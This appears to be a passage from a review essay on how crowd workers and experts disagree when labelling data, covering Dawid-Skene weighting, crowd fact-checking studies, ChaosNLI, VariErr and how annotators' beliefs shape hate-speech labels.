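Some workers in these tasks were much more accurate than others, and a small number did a large share of the labelling. Snow and colleagues therefore tried weighting each vote by the worker's record. They used Dawid and Skene's model of worker error, in which each label shifts the odds that the answer is yes, depending on how often that worker gives that label when the right answer is yes and when it is no. But they estimated those rates from expert-labelled items rather than from the workers' own consensus.

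Suppose a worker says yes to 95 per cent of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but also to 60 per cent of those in which it doesn't. A yes from this worker shifts the odds towards yes by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. A no shifts them the other way by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8 to 1, because this worker rarely says no when the second sentence does follow. A plain vote would count the two answers equally. Someone who clicks at random gets a ratio of 1 and has no influence, and the answers of someone who has mixed up the two buttons count in reverse.

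The correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on entailment and 3.4 points on the order of events, across panels of two to ten workers. Snow's team tested it on items they had not used to estimate the workers' error rates, so the gain doesn't come from fitting the correction to the test items. Accuracy here means agreement with experts, however, so the correction carries over any mistakes the experts made. If the item about the Egyptian president had been among those used to assess workers, nine people would have lost influence for reading it correctly. The correction still assumes that the workers' errors are independent.

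Snow and colleagues also used the emotion ratings to train a simple program that predicts a headline's emotions from its words. On five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one worker's rating per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest this is because different workers rated different headlines, so no one person's habits affected the whole training set. The predictions were poor in either case, with average correlations below 0.2. Still, the result fits what Reidsma and Carletta found in simulation, where a consistent habit did more damage than scattered mistakes.

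### Groups that apply different standards

The word-similarity scores in Snow's study were almost identical to those from earlier studies with other people. This is limited evidence that it hardly matters whom a project asks, because the word pairs were simple, such as "boy" and "lad" or "noon" and "string", and almost every adult English speaker knows these words equally well.

In 2015, Sen, Giesel and Gold collected 7,921 judgements of how related two concepts are from 72 scholars and 39 Mechanical Turk workers. The two communities produced significantly different gold standards. Such differences can arise without either group making a mistake, since a historian may see a close connection between two treaties that mean nothing to most people. Algorithms that scored well against crowd workers' labels did significantly worse against other communities' labels. Researchers had therefore been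 treating agreement with Mechanical Turk workers' labels as a measure of how well an algorithm matched people in general, when it measured how well the algorithm matched those workers.

The contrast is sharper for media bias, because crowd workers and trained annotators labelled the same 1,700 sentences from American news articles. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) asked eight trained annotators whether each sentence was biased in its word choice, then compared their labels with earlier ones from ten crowd workers per sentence.

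| | Crowd workers | Trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Sentences with a majority for "biased" | 59.9% | 43.9% |
| Sentences with a majority for "not biased" | 31.4% | 47.1% |
| Words marked as biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |

The crowd called 16 per cent more of the dataset biased, so it labelled as biased at least 270 sentences that the trained group did not. Spinde and colleagues conclude that the trained annotators' labels are better, citing their higher agreement. But the "experts" were master's students whom the team had trained with detailed guidelines and weekly discussions. The team kept labels only if the annotators could explain them, and discarded one annotator's labels that failed this test. People who learn the same definition from the same teachers will agree more often, whether or not the definition is good. The guidelines also taught them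 to separate bias from language that is merely polarising. Crowd workers had much shorter instructions and may have counted both.

Even the trained group's alpha of 0.39 is far below the 0.67 that researchers usually treat as tolerable. The labelling was also expensive, at roughly €10,000 in total. Annotators earned €15 an hour and labelled about 40 sentences per hour. Training made them stricter and more consistent, but without an independent test of bias, nobody can say how many of the crowd's extra labels were errors.

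### Crowds as fact-checkers

It should be easier to settle whether a news story is true, at least when the story makes a definite claim. Social media companies want crowds to help because professional fact-checkers can't keep up with the number of posts. Some have already moved away from professionals. Meta, for example, announced in January 2025 that it would replace its third-party fact-checking (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*).

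Two studies from 2021 reached opposite conclusions about whether crowds can fact-check articles well enough. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as worth checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles each, and spent an average of 36 seconds per article. Half of them also saw the publisher's name. Both groups rated the articles on seven scales, including accuracy and trustworthiness. Allen's team averaged these ratings into a single score, then simulated politically balanced crowds by randomly drawing equal numbers of ratings from Democrats and Republicans.

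The fact-checkers' scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When workers knew the publisher, the average score of eight workers had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62. Ten workers cost about 90 cents per article.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They asked ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers to evaluate 135 popular articles from low-quality news sources within 72 hours of publication. Two members of the team, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), report in *A Modest Ox* that crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict on fewer than 63 per cent of articles. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8 per cent of the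 time. Restricting the crowd to people with high political knowledge raised its score only to 64 per cent. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68 per cent, just short of the professional benchmark of 69.4 per cent on the same test articles.

### Scoring, evidence and timing

Part of the contradiction comes from how Allen's team kept score. They compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with another individual. An average is easier to predict than one person's rating because it contains fewer quirks. If fact-checkers have a correlation of 0.62 with one another and use the scale to a similar extent, a crowd that has a correlation of 0.66 with their average will have a correlation with a single fact-checker of about

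0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.57

That is lower than 0.62. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues noticed this problem in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) and found the like-for-like figures in the appendix to Allen's paper. In those figures, even a crowd of about fifty workers did slightly worse than one fact-checker.

Resnick's team then tested new crowds on 368 articles from both studies' collections, and scored both the crowds and the journalists against a single journalist outside the panel. One group of workers opened each article and rated how misleading it was. A second group also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. A third group reviewed links from the second group, including those most popular with liberals and with conservatives, but did not search themselves. Each article received 54 ratings in each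 condition, split equally between liberals, moderates and conservatives.

| | Read article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |
| Correlation between liberals and conservatives | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

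Workers did much better when they searched for evidence. Sixteen workers who had each done their own search predicted a journalist's rating as well as three other journalists could, while 54 workers who had only read the article did worse than two journalists. Workers who reviewed shared links agreed more with one another than those who had searched for themselves, but large panels of them did worse, so choosing a method by agreement alone would have favored the less accurate one. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led workers into the same mistakes, whereas Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently.

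The benefit of searching may be somewhat overstated, because the workers who stayed in the search condition may have been more diligent to begin with. The team had to recruit 2,185 people to get 622 qualified workers for that condition, compared with 1,530 for a similar number in the reading condition.

The kind of article also seems to matter, although less than one might expect. Sanderson and Tucker suggest that ordinary people find low-quality sources harder to judge than the mixture of sources in Allen's study. But when Resnick's team separately analyzed the articles from fringe sources in Godel's collection, 19 workers still did better than three journalists. Both groups did worse on these articles, so the crowd had a lower standard to meet. On political articles from Allen's collection, however, even 54 workers who had searched for evidence did worse than three journalists, though the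 sample was small.

The amount of text that people read doesn't easily explain why Godel's crowd did worse either, since its members saw whole articles while Allen's workers saw only headlines and opening sentences. Timing is a more plausible explanation, because Godel's respondents judged stories that were at most three days old, often before anyone had published a correction, whereas many of Allen's articles were months or years old. Resnick's workers also rated articles weeks or months after publication, so their success doesn't show that a crowd could assess breaking news. Chance may also have contributed. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with only 135 articles, an accuracy of about 65 per cent has a margin of error of eight percentage points either way.

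The wording of the question and the range of answers matter too. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) had about 600 American workers assess 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Workers had to find supporting evidence through a search engine that hid the websites where the expert verdicts appeared. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales, which had three, six and 101 levels. Experts had rated the American statements on six levels, and the crowd could barely distinguish "false" from "pants on fire", the label for the most outrageous falsehoods. When the team merged the experts' six levels into two, the workers' average ratings clearly separated the truer statements from the falser ones.

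Agreement between individual workers in that study was very low, with alphas between 0.07 and 0.13, but the averages were still informative, as the mathematics of voting allows. They also matched the experts' ratings more closely than majority votes did, because a vote discards the losing ratings. If six of ten workers rate a statement "false", the majority label is "false" whether the other four chose "true" or "pants on fire". In a later study, La Barbera, Maddalena and Soprano obtained considerably higher agreement between workers and experts by using a better crowdsourcing platform and redesigning the task. Low agreement may therefore be due to the task as much as to the workers.

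Reviewers of this research still differ in emphasis. In *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) argue that the wisdom of crowds can help to find misinformation. In *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) conclude that community efforts are valuable but cannot replace professionals. Both can be right, because a crowd may judge well enough to decide which of a million posts deserve a closer look but not well enough to give the final verdict.

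### Party, confidence and liking for the speaker

Every study that compared workers with experts by political group found that workers' politics affected their ratings. In Allen's study, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. Resnick and colleagues found that four liberal workers who had only read an article could match a journalist, while 18 conservative workers could not. After searching for evidence, three liberals or six conservatives were enough. On political articles from Allen's collection, searching also raised the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings from 0.69 to 0.81, so some of the partisan gap came from judging without evidence.

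Roitero and colleagues found that liberal workers distinguished true statements from false ones better than conservative workers did, and that opponents of a wall on the Mexican border did better than supporters. The party workers identified with made no significant difference. Workers who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking also did better, but the correlation was weak (0.15).

Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) studied how such biases work in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, starting with existing ratings of the same 180 statements by another 200 workers. They converted the workers' and experts' labels to a three-point scale of −1 (negative), 0 (in between) and 1 (positive). Workers rated statements 0.32 points too high on average. Those who called themselves Republican or very conservative overrated statements more than others did, and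 workers who felt more confident made larger errors.

Workers also tended to overrate statements from their own side slightly. This bias made the average worker more accurate about the other side, because suspicion of opponents offset a general tendency to believe statements too readily. Suppose a worker rates everything 0.3 points too high, then adds 0.2 for politicians they like and subtracts 0.2 for those they dislike. Their ratings are 0.5 points too high for politicians they like but only 0.1 too high for those they dislike. Removing the partisan bias alone would increase the error for disliked politicians to 0.3 points.

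Draws and colleagues treated these patterns as hypotheses and tested them on new workers, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. The new data supported two of the suspected biases, overconfidence and the affect heuristic (letting one's liking for a speaker influence one's judgement of what the speaker says). Workers' belief in science also affected their accuracy.

A politically balanced crowd removes these biases only if they are equal and opposite. If liberals rate an article one point too high and conservatives rate it one point too low, the average is correct. If only one group is wrong by a point, the average is still wrong by half a point, and adding more workers won't help. Allen and colleagues expect partisan biases to be roughly symmetrical, but the biases in the ratings that Draws's team analysed were not. Balance made little difference to accuracy in Allen's study,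 where a crowd of 26 Democrats did not agree with the fact-checkers significantly more than a balanced crowd of the same size did. Balance may matter more for public trust. Allen's team cites a survey in which 70 per cent of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased.

Those Republicans could be right, and the comparison with journalists can't show whether they are. Resnick's team describes a rating as the sum of the truth, an offset shared by the rater's group, and individual noise. Averaging many ratings reduces the noise but not the group's offset. Liberals' ratings were closer to the journalists' ratings, which could mean that liberals judged the articles more accurately or that the journalists leaned the same way. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit both explanations.

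### Experts as the measuring stick

All of these comparisons treat the experts' labels as correct, but experts often disagree too. In Allen's study, the three fact-checkers all chose the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) for only 49.3 per cent of articles, and chose three different ones for 8.7 per cent. After discussing a trial batch with the fact-checkers, the researchers concluded that the disagreements were reasoned, with no sign of carelessness or misunderstanding. The crowd did better where the experts were unanimous. In pairs where most fact-checkers had rated only one article true, the crowd scored that article higher at least 90 per cent of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous about both articles, and 74 to 78 per cent of the time when they were split.

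Experts seem to agree more about whether a statement is false than about how false it is. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of The Washington Post and PolitiFact on false and misleading statements Donald Trump made during his first presidency. The two organisations agreed almost completely on the basic verdict but only moderately on the degree of deception. The high agreement on the verdict is weaker evidence than it appears, because the statements had already been picked out as false or misleading, so few were likely to be rated true.

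Disagreement among experts limits the score that even a perfect crowd could get. The journalists' ratings in Resnick's study had an average correlation of 0.65 with one another. If each journalist's rating were the truth plus an independent random error, a perfectly accurate rating would have a correlation of only √0.65, or about 0.81, with a single journalist's. Eighteen workers who had searched for evidence reached 0.74, which is about 0.07 below that limit and 0.26 below a perfect 1.

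If journalists share some of their errors, however, a crowd that makes the same errors can score higher than a more accurate crowd. The comparison counts every match as a success, so it can't reveal a mistake that the crowd and the experts both make. Snow and colleagues found the mistake about the Egyptian president because the workers disagreed with the answer key, and anyone who reread the sentence could see who was right. A reader can't settle whether a news article deserves a four or a five for being misleading just by rereading it.

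## What happens when many people label the same item

When experts disagree, a researcher can collect many more labels for the same item and see whether opinion settles on one answer. If workers disagree only because some of them make mistakes, fifty or a hundred labels should mostly agree. If the item allows two readings, the labels should split into two groups that persist as more people answer. With only five labels, either kind of item could produce a three-to-two vote.

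### Fifty ratings per sentence pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, ran this test on 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five datasets that included SNLI and MultiNLI. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers read each pair and moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. The researchers then removed workers whose ratings bore little relation to anyone else's or who left too few usable answers. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

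For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the pattern to expect if everyone aimed at the same answer and missed it by varying amounts. The other could combine several bell curves. They then checked which model better predicted those ten ratings, because a second curve that only captured quirks in the ratings used for fitting would predict new ones badly.

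For most pairs, one curve was enough to describe the ratings. For 20 per cent, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and there were rarely more than two sizeable groups. In one divided pair, workers disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. In another, they disagreed about whether something must be true because a person confesses to it. These disagreements are about what words mean, and extra votes can only measure the size of each group.

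Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences leave out too much and each reader fills the gap differently. They swapped one word in a Wikipedia sentence for a related word and asked raters to judge the inference from the two words alone, from the sentences, or from a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with each addition, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, raters broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group judged the picnicking sentence false, while a smaller group stayed neutral. The experiment counts against the idea that context would make people agree, but it gives little reason to think that context makes them disagree more. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could spread the ratings by itself, and the evidence for separate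 groups was no stronger with paragraphs than with sentences.

### A hundred labels where there had been five

A slider makes it hard to compare new judgements with old labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the original multiple-choice format and collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers SNLI, MultiNLI and αNLI, a test in which people choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

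| Source | Items relabelled | Basis of the old label | New majority differs from old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | Five votes | 24.97% |
| MultiNLI | 1,599 | Five votes | 31.77% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | One label | 10.64% |

The high SNLI and MultiNLI figures come only from items that Nie's team chose because the first vote had been three to two, the closest split in each dataset. The changed labels make up 3.78 per cent of the roughly 10,000 pairs from which the team picked the SNLI items, and 5.08 per cent for MultiNLI. Those shares are minimums, because some labels that won four or five votes might also change. The team also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which the first five votes had been unanimous. Annotators agreed much more on these than on the three-to-two pairs, though not always unanimously.

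Some pairs with close original votes also divided the new workers evenly. In one, a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and workers judged whether the person is "falling to safety". The original vote was three to two for entailment, and the new one was 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. On other pairs, the new workers mostly agreed. Three of the five original workers judged that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral.

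Much of this instability comes from the size of the vote. Suppose that 55 per cent of all potential workers would call a pair neutral and 45 per cent would call it entailment. By Condorcet's formula, the chance that neutral wins at least three of five votes is

0.337 + 0.206 + 0.050 = 0.593

The vote therefore goes against the more common view about 41 per cent of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake. With 100 voters, it would still go against that view about 13 per cent of the time and tie another 5 per cent. If 80 per cent of workers held the more common view, a vote of five would go against it only 6 per cent of the time.

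In a three-to-two vote, two votes on each side cancel out, so the result is no more reliable than a single vote. If three quarters of workers hold one view, a three-to-two vote will favour the other view one time in four. SNLI's reversal rate of 25 per cent is therefore roughly what chance would produce if the larger camp averaged 75 per cent of workers. For MultiNLI, the larger camp would have to average 68 per cent. The reversals alone don't suggest that the original workers were careless. A pair as lopsided as the one with the headphones may also reflect SNLI's request that people imagine a single photographed scene, in which a woman with headphones is very probably listening to music.

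Majority labels are much more repeatable when more people vote. For 200 items from each source, Nie and colleagues recruited another 100 people who had not worked on the first round. The second panel's majority matched the first panel's on 94 per cent of the SNLI items, 86 per cent of the MultiNLI items and 97 per cent of the αNLI items. It matched the old gold labels on only 77.5, 66 and 88.5 per cent, respectively. The two panels also divided in similar proportions, which suggests that the share of people choosing each label stabilises in larger votes even though they still disagree.

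Random clicking is unlikely to explain the splits. Each worker had to pass an entry test of five easy items, which 40 per cent failed on the SNLI and MultiNLI task. Those who passed then got hidden check items throughout the work, and anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75 per cent lost access. More than 95 per cent of 50 earlier workers had agreed on the label for each check item. These easy checks were good at catching people who weren't reading, but they cannot rule out shared errors on tricky sentences.

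A hundred labels per item is expensive. Aroyo and Welty (2015) found in *Truth Is a Lie* that 15 to 20 workers per sentence produced the same spread of answers as any larger number up to 50, while ten did not. But in the experiment they describe in detail, they added up the answers across 30 sentences. Fifteen labels per item may be enough to show how a crowd divides over a whole dataset, but for one evenly split item the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, compared with about ten for 100 labels.

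### Model scores on divided items

Nie's team also tested nine language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and sorted the items by how much each one's 100 labels varied. Accuracy was about 90 per cent on the items where people agreed most and about 50 per cent where they agreed least. These models are now outdated, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

Items that divide people limit the score any system can get, however capable it is. Suppose 55 per cent of people hold one view on each item, and the answer key records the majority vote of five workers. A model that always picks the more common view would be marked correct on only 59 per cent of these items. To do better, it would have to predict how those particular five workers voted.

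A model may match a dataset's original labels more often than a new group of human raters does. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the original labels for 100 SNLI pairs with the majority label from new raters and with the output of a BERT model trained on the rest of SNLI. The new majority matched the original label on 79 per cent of pairs, and BERT matched it on 89 per cent. On MultiNLI, the figures were 71 and 82 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, because the researchers had to convert slider positions into three labels. The pairs also came from the training data, where most SNLI labels record only what the sentence's writer intended. Unlike the new raters, BERT had seen hundreds of thousands of labels made in the same way.

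### The argument that one correct label is a fiction

Aroyo and Welty call the belief in a single correct interpretation the first of seven "myths" about human annotation. Their main evidence comes from medical sentences in which annotators had to name the relation between two terms. In one sentence, patients with severe kidney failure who receive gadolinium agents show signs of a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators said that the agents cause the disease, and others said that it is a side effect. In the labelling scheme, a cause is sufficient to produce the condition, while a side effect is something that may occur. Most experts couldn't tell which relation the sentence expresses, so a gold label for it would record a distinction that the writer never made.

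More detailed instructions can produce agreement without making the labels better. Under one set of guidelines that Aroyo and Welty cite, annotators had to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to treat a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos of the capital as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with one another, but many ordinary readers would conclude that she had left.

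Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but these examples support only a much weaker claim. The gadolinium sentence shows that a set of labels can force a choice the text leaves open. It doesn't show that all labels are equally good, and their own method doesn't treat them as equal, since it classes a worker as low quality for repeatedly disagreeing with the crowd and agreeing with no other individual. Like the Dawid-Skene method, this rule can penalise the one annotator who is right.

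Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts a single gold label for questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. She rejects it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, and for many questions about meaning. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that at least one side must be wrong. She asks researchers to publish every annotator's label so that later users can see the variation that a majority vote removes.

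One alternative to a majority vote is to score each possible label. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, give the example of ten workers describing a sound in keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", and one each "echo" and "loud". A majority vote keeps only "animal". Their method scores "animal" at 0.79 and "dog barking" at 0.47, so it also keeps the more informative description. They report better results than majority voting on four tasks, although they judged quality against a reference set that combined experts' labels with the crowd's.

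Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) make the broadest version of the argument in *Position*, holding that people construct every answer key, even one that rests on instrument readings. In one of their examples, a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74 per cent accuracy. After researchers merged the types into five, a new model reached 92 per cent. Neither key is the true one, and which is more useful depends on what the people planning a rover landing need to know. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several keys for the same problem and comparing the results on each.

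Another of their examples shows a limit to the argument, because an answer key that people construct can still be wrong. A widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and its makers chose to put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. That was sensible for anyone planning to eat the mushrooms, but some of those labels may be false, because a mushroom's effect on the body doesn't depend on how anyone classified it.

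### Disagreement that is plain error

Workers can also disagree when only one answer is right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) covers sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a missing activity. The paper attributes the workers' disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a scenario other than the first one that comes to mind. Typically only one label was correct, so keeping all the labels would have preserved mistakes.

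*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on labelling abusive comments, suggests separating two kinds of disagreement by giving raters more information and time. Disagreement from missing context, haste or lack of expertise should then shrink, while differences of opinion should remain. A hundred labels collected once cannot show which kind a split contains, because each worker answers each item only once and gives no reason.

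*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore used only four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, and asked each to do much more. They labelled 500 pairs from the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI, choosing one or more labels for each pair and writing a sentence to justify every choice. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it to an item rejected their own explanation for it.

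For one pair, annotators judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5, given that a newspaper's price for them "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". In the first round, the annotators used all three labels. All four later rejected the explanation for entailment, including the person who had written it. The annotator who had chosen contradiction also withdrew that label, since a low minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, and only neutral remained.

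By this test, about 15 per cent of the labels were errors (129 out of 878, counting each label once per item), so at most 129 of the 500 items contained one. The items all had close votes, so the error rate for MultiNLI as a whole is probably lower. Removing every choice that the annotator who made it had rejected raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) only from 0.35 to 0.50, and the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each. Close votes on sentence pairs therefore reflect some plain error and a good deal of real variation in how people judge them.

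The test for error can accept a mistake as valid if the annotator repeats it a month later, and it can count a reasonable reading as an error if the annotator gives it up after seeing colleagues' explanations. In the preprint example, two of the other annotators thought the explanation for contradiction made sense, and it counted as an error only because the annotator who wrote it had changed their mind.

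Crowd votes are poor at separating mistakes from minority readings. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked their trained annotators' labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors. For each of the other 65, at least one annotator who had given the label still stood by it a month later. Ranking the labels by how often the other annotators had accepted the explanations for them did better, with 47 errors in the top 100. The researchers conclude that a few trained people can detect errors better than a large crowd. But the trained annotators had read explanations that the crowd never saw, and their own later judgments determined which labels counted as errors.

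### Splitting disagreement into its sources

A person who labels an item twice provides information that two people who label it once cannot. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use this to divide disagreement into parts, borrowing a method that psychologists and survey researchers apply to test scores. In their basic model, the tendency of annotator i to give item j its correct label on occasion t is

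Y*_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The first term, μ_j, is the item's true label. The others describe what helps or hinders the annotator, and Chew's team illustrates them with fact-checking. For item difficulty (β_j), the example is a vague claim that a study "proves that coffee cures depression", which may mislead everyone. For stable personal tendency (ρ_i), it is an annotator with no medical knowledge, who may get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time. For passing noise (σ_ijt), it is a tired annotator who clicks "false" on the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, despite knowing it is true.

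A second version of the model drops the assumption that all annotators are aiming at the same answer. It replaces μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the lasting difference between annotator i's reading of item j and the shared reading. If one annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, neither has made an error by their own standard.

Chew's team applied these ideas to the VariErr annotations, asking three separate questions about them. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variation in the answers. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

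| Source of variation | Does the label differ from the consensus? | Does the annotator later reject it? | Does a given reviewer accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| The person who gave the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| The person reviewing it | – | – | 1.16 |
| The particular pairing of the two | – | – | 0.23 |
| The round of labelling | 0.05 | – | – |

Whether a label deviated from the consensus depended most on the item. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a deviating label, although some of that link is built in because the team identified ambiguous items partly from the annotators' own answers. Whether annotators later rejected their own labels depended almost entirely on the annotator. Ambiguity reduced the odds of a rejection by about a third, so annotators tended to stand by their choices on the items that divided them. The third column shows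 that some reviewers were much stricter than others. On a typical item, a reviewer one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76 per cent of labels, while one standard deviation more lenient would mean accepting about 97 per cent.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but their figures are also consistent with a mixture of the two. The item had about four times as much influence on a reviewer's verdict as the pairing of annotator and reviewer, which they regard as the distinguishing sign of label variation. A simpler possible explanation for the large personal differences in the second column is that some people admit mistakes more readily than others. Chew's team describes the result as "evidence toward, not a proof of" label variation, and notes that two annotators may agree consistently because they share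 a bad shortcut. The study covers one task and four people, and it had no information about their backgrounds that might explain their tendencies.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found further evidence that the tendencies are stable. They trained a program to recognise which of the four VariErr annotators had written a label and its explanation, after reducing the influence of the sentence pair itself. The program was right 57 per cent of the time from a single example and 96 per cent of the time from the average of 50 examples, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It probably relied partly on writing style, since one annotator wrote longer explanations and another used more words like "may" and "could". But the annotators also differed in the labels they favoured, with one choosing neutral most often and another contradiction. A steady preference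 for neutral could come from carefully reading what each sentence leaves open or from consistently misunderstanding the task.

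## Whose judgement the label records: annotators' identity, beliefs and instructions

Researchers have tried to explain consistent differences like those among the four VariErr annotators by asking annotators about their age, politics, personality and beliefs, then comparing the answers with the labels. Labels are most strongly linked to beliefs that bear directly on the text. Age, gender and race are much weaker predictors of how one person will label, although they can still change the result of a vote. Detailed instructions can largely override personal opinion.

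### Two posts and 170 annotators

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, broke the judgement of hate speech into parts. With the help of experts, they turned 98 published definitions and seven interviews into 39 statements about a post, such as "This post encourages violence" and "This writer probably fears foreigners". They then asked 170 annotators, most of them from Prolific, to rate two social media posts, one hateful and one neutral, against these statements. After a statistical analysis, they kept 13 statements covering five aspects of the judgement, including incitement to violence and groundless accusation.

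The annotators also gave their age and took a ten-question personality test. Older and younger annotators showed different patterns of answers, as did people who scored high and low on each of the test's five traits. For example, extraverts and introverts differed on the statements about groundless accusation and fear of a group.

These differences need not affect the final label. A model with the same typical answers for both age groups fitted the data about as well as one that let them differ. The fit became significantly worse only when the amount of unexplained scatter was also held equal. This suggests that some answers were noisier in one age group, but not that older people are more or less likely to call a post hateful. Sang and Stanton conclude that age and personality had a "substantial influence" on labelling, which goes further than this evidence. Also, 143 of the 170 annotators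 were aged 18 to 33, which left only 27 in the older group.

Two posts can establish very little about hate speech in general. If extraverts and introverts respond differently to a single hateful post, the cause may be that post's target or wording, and another post might reverse the difference. Sang and Stanton acknowledge that they used the minimum number of posts and call for tests on a wider variety of them.

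### Beliefs about race

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) used more posts and asked annotators about beliefs more closely related to those posts. In it, 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained swear words that did not refer to any group. Five were in African American English, a variety common among Black Americans. The other five expressed prejudice against Black people, in one case by asking why there is no white history month.

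The workers also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. One measured racist beliefs with questions about resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality. The table shows the correlations between some of these attitudes and the workers' average ratings of the five anti-Black posts.

| Annotator's attitude | Rating as offensive | Rating as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
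| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that workers' scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in their average ratings of racism. Part of this correlation holds almost by definition, because a person who resents minorities for their supposed advantages is unlikely to see racism in a post that makes the same complaint.

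Workers' race mattered less. On average, Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white workers rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

Sap and colleagues then ran a study that was more like an ordinary labelling project, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts, but the effect was smaller. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The annotators' race made no significant difference to their ratings of these posts in either study.

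An annotator can therefore be lenient about one type of post and strict about another. In the first study, conservative workers gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts but higher ones to posts that merely contained swearing. This is a problem for methods such as Dawid and Skene's, which give each annotator fixed error rates. Someone who overlooks racism and overreacts to swearing may appear to have average error rates, even though both habits would affect the answer key.

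### A crowd and its experts on chatbot safety

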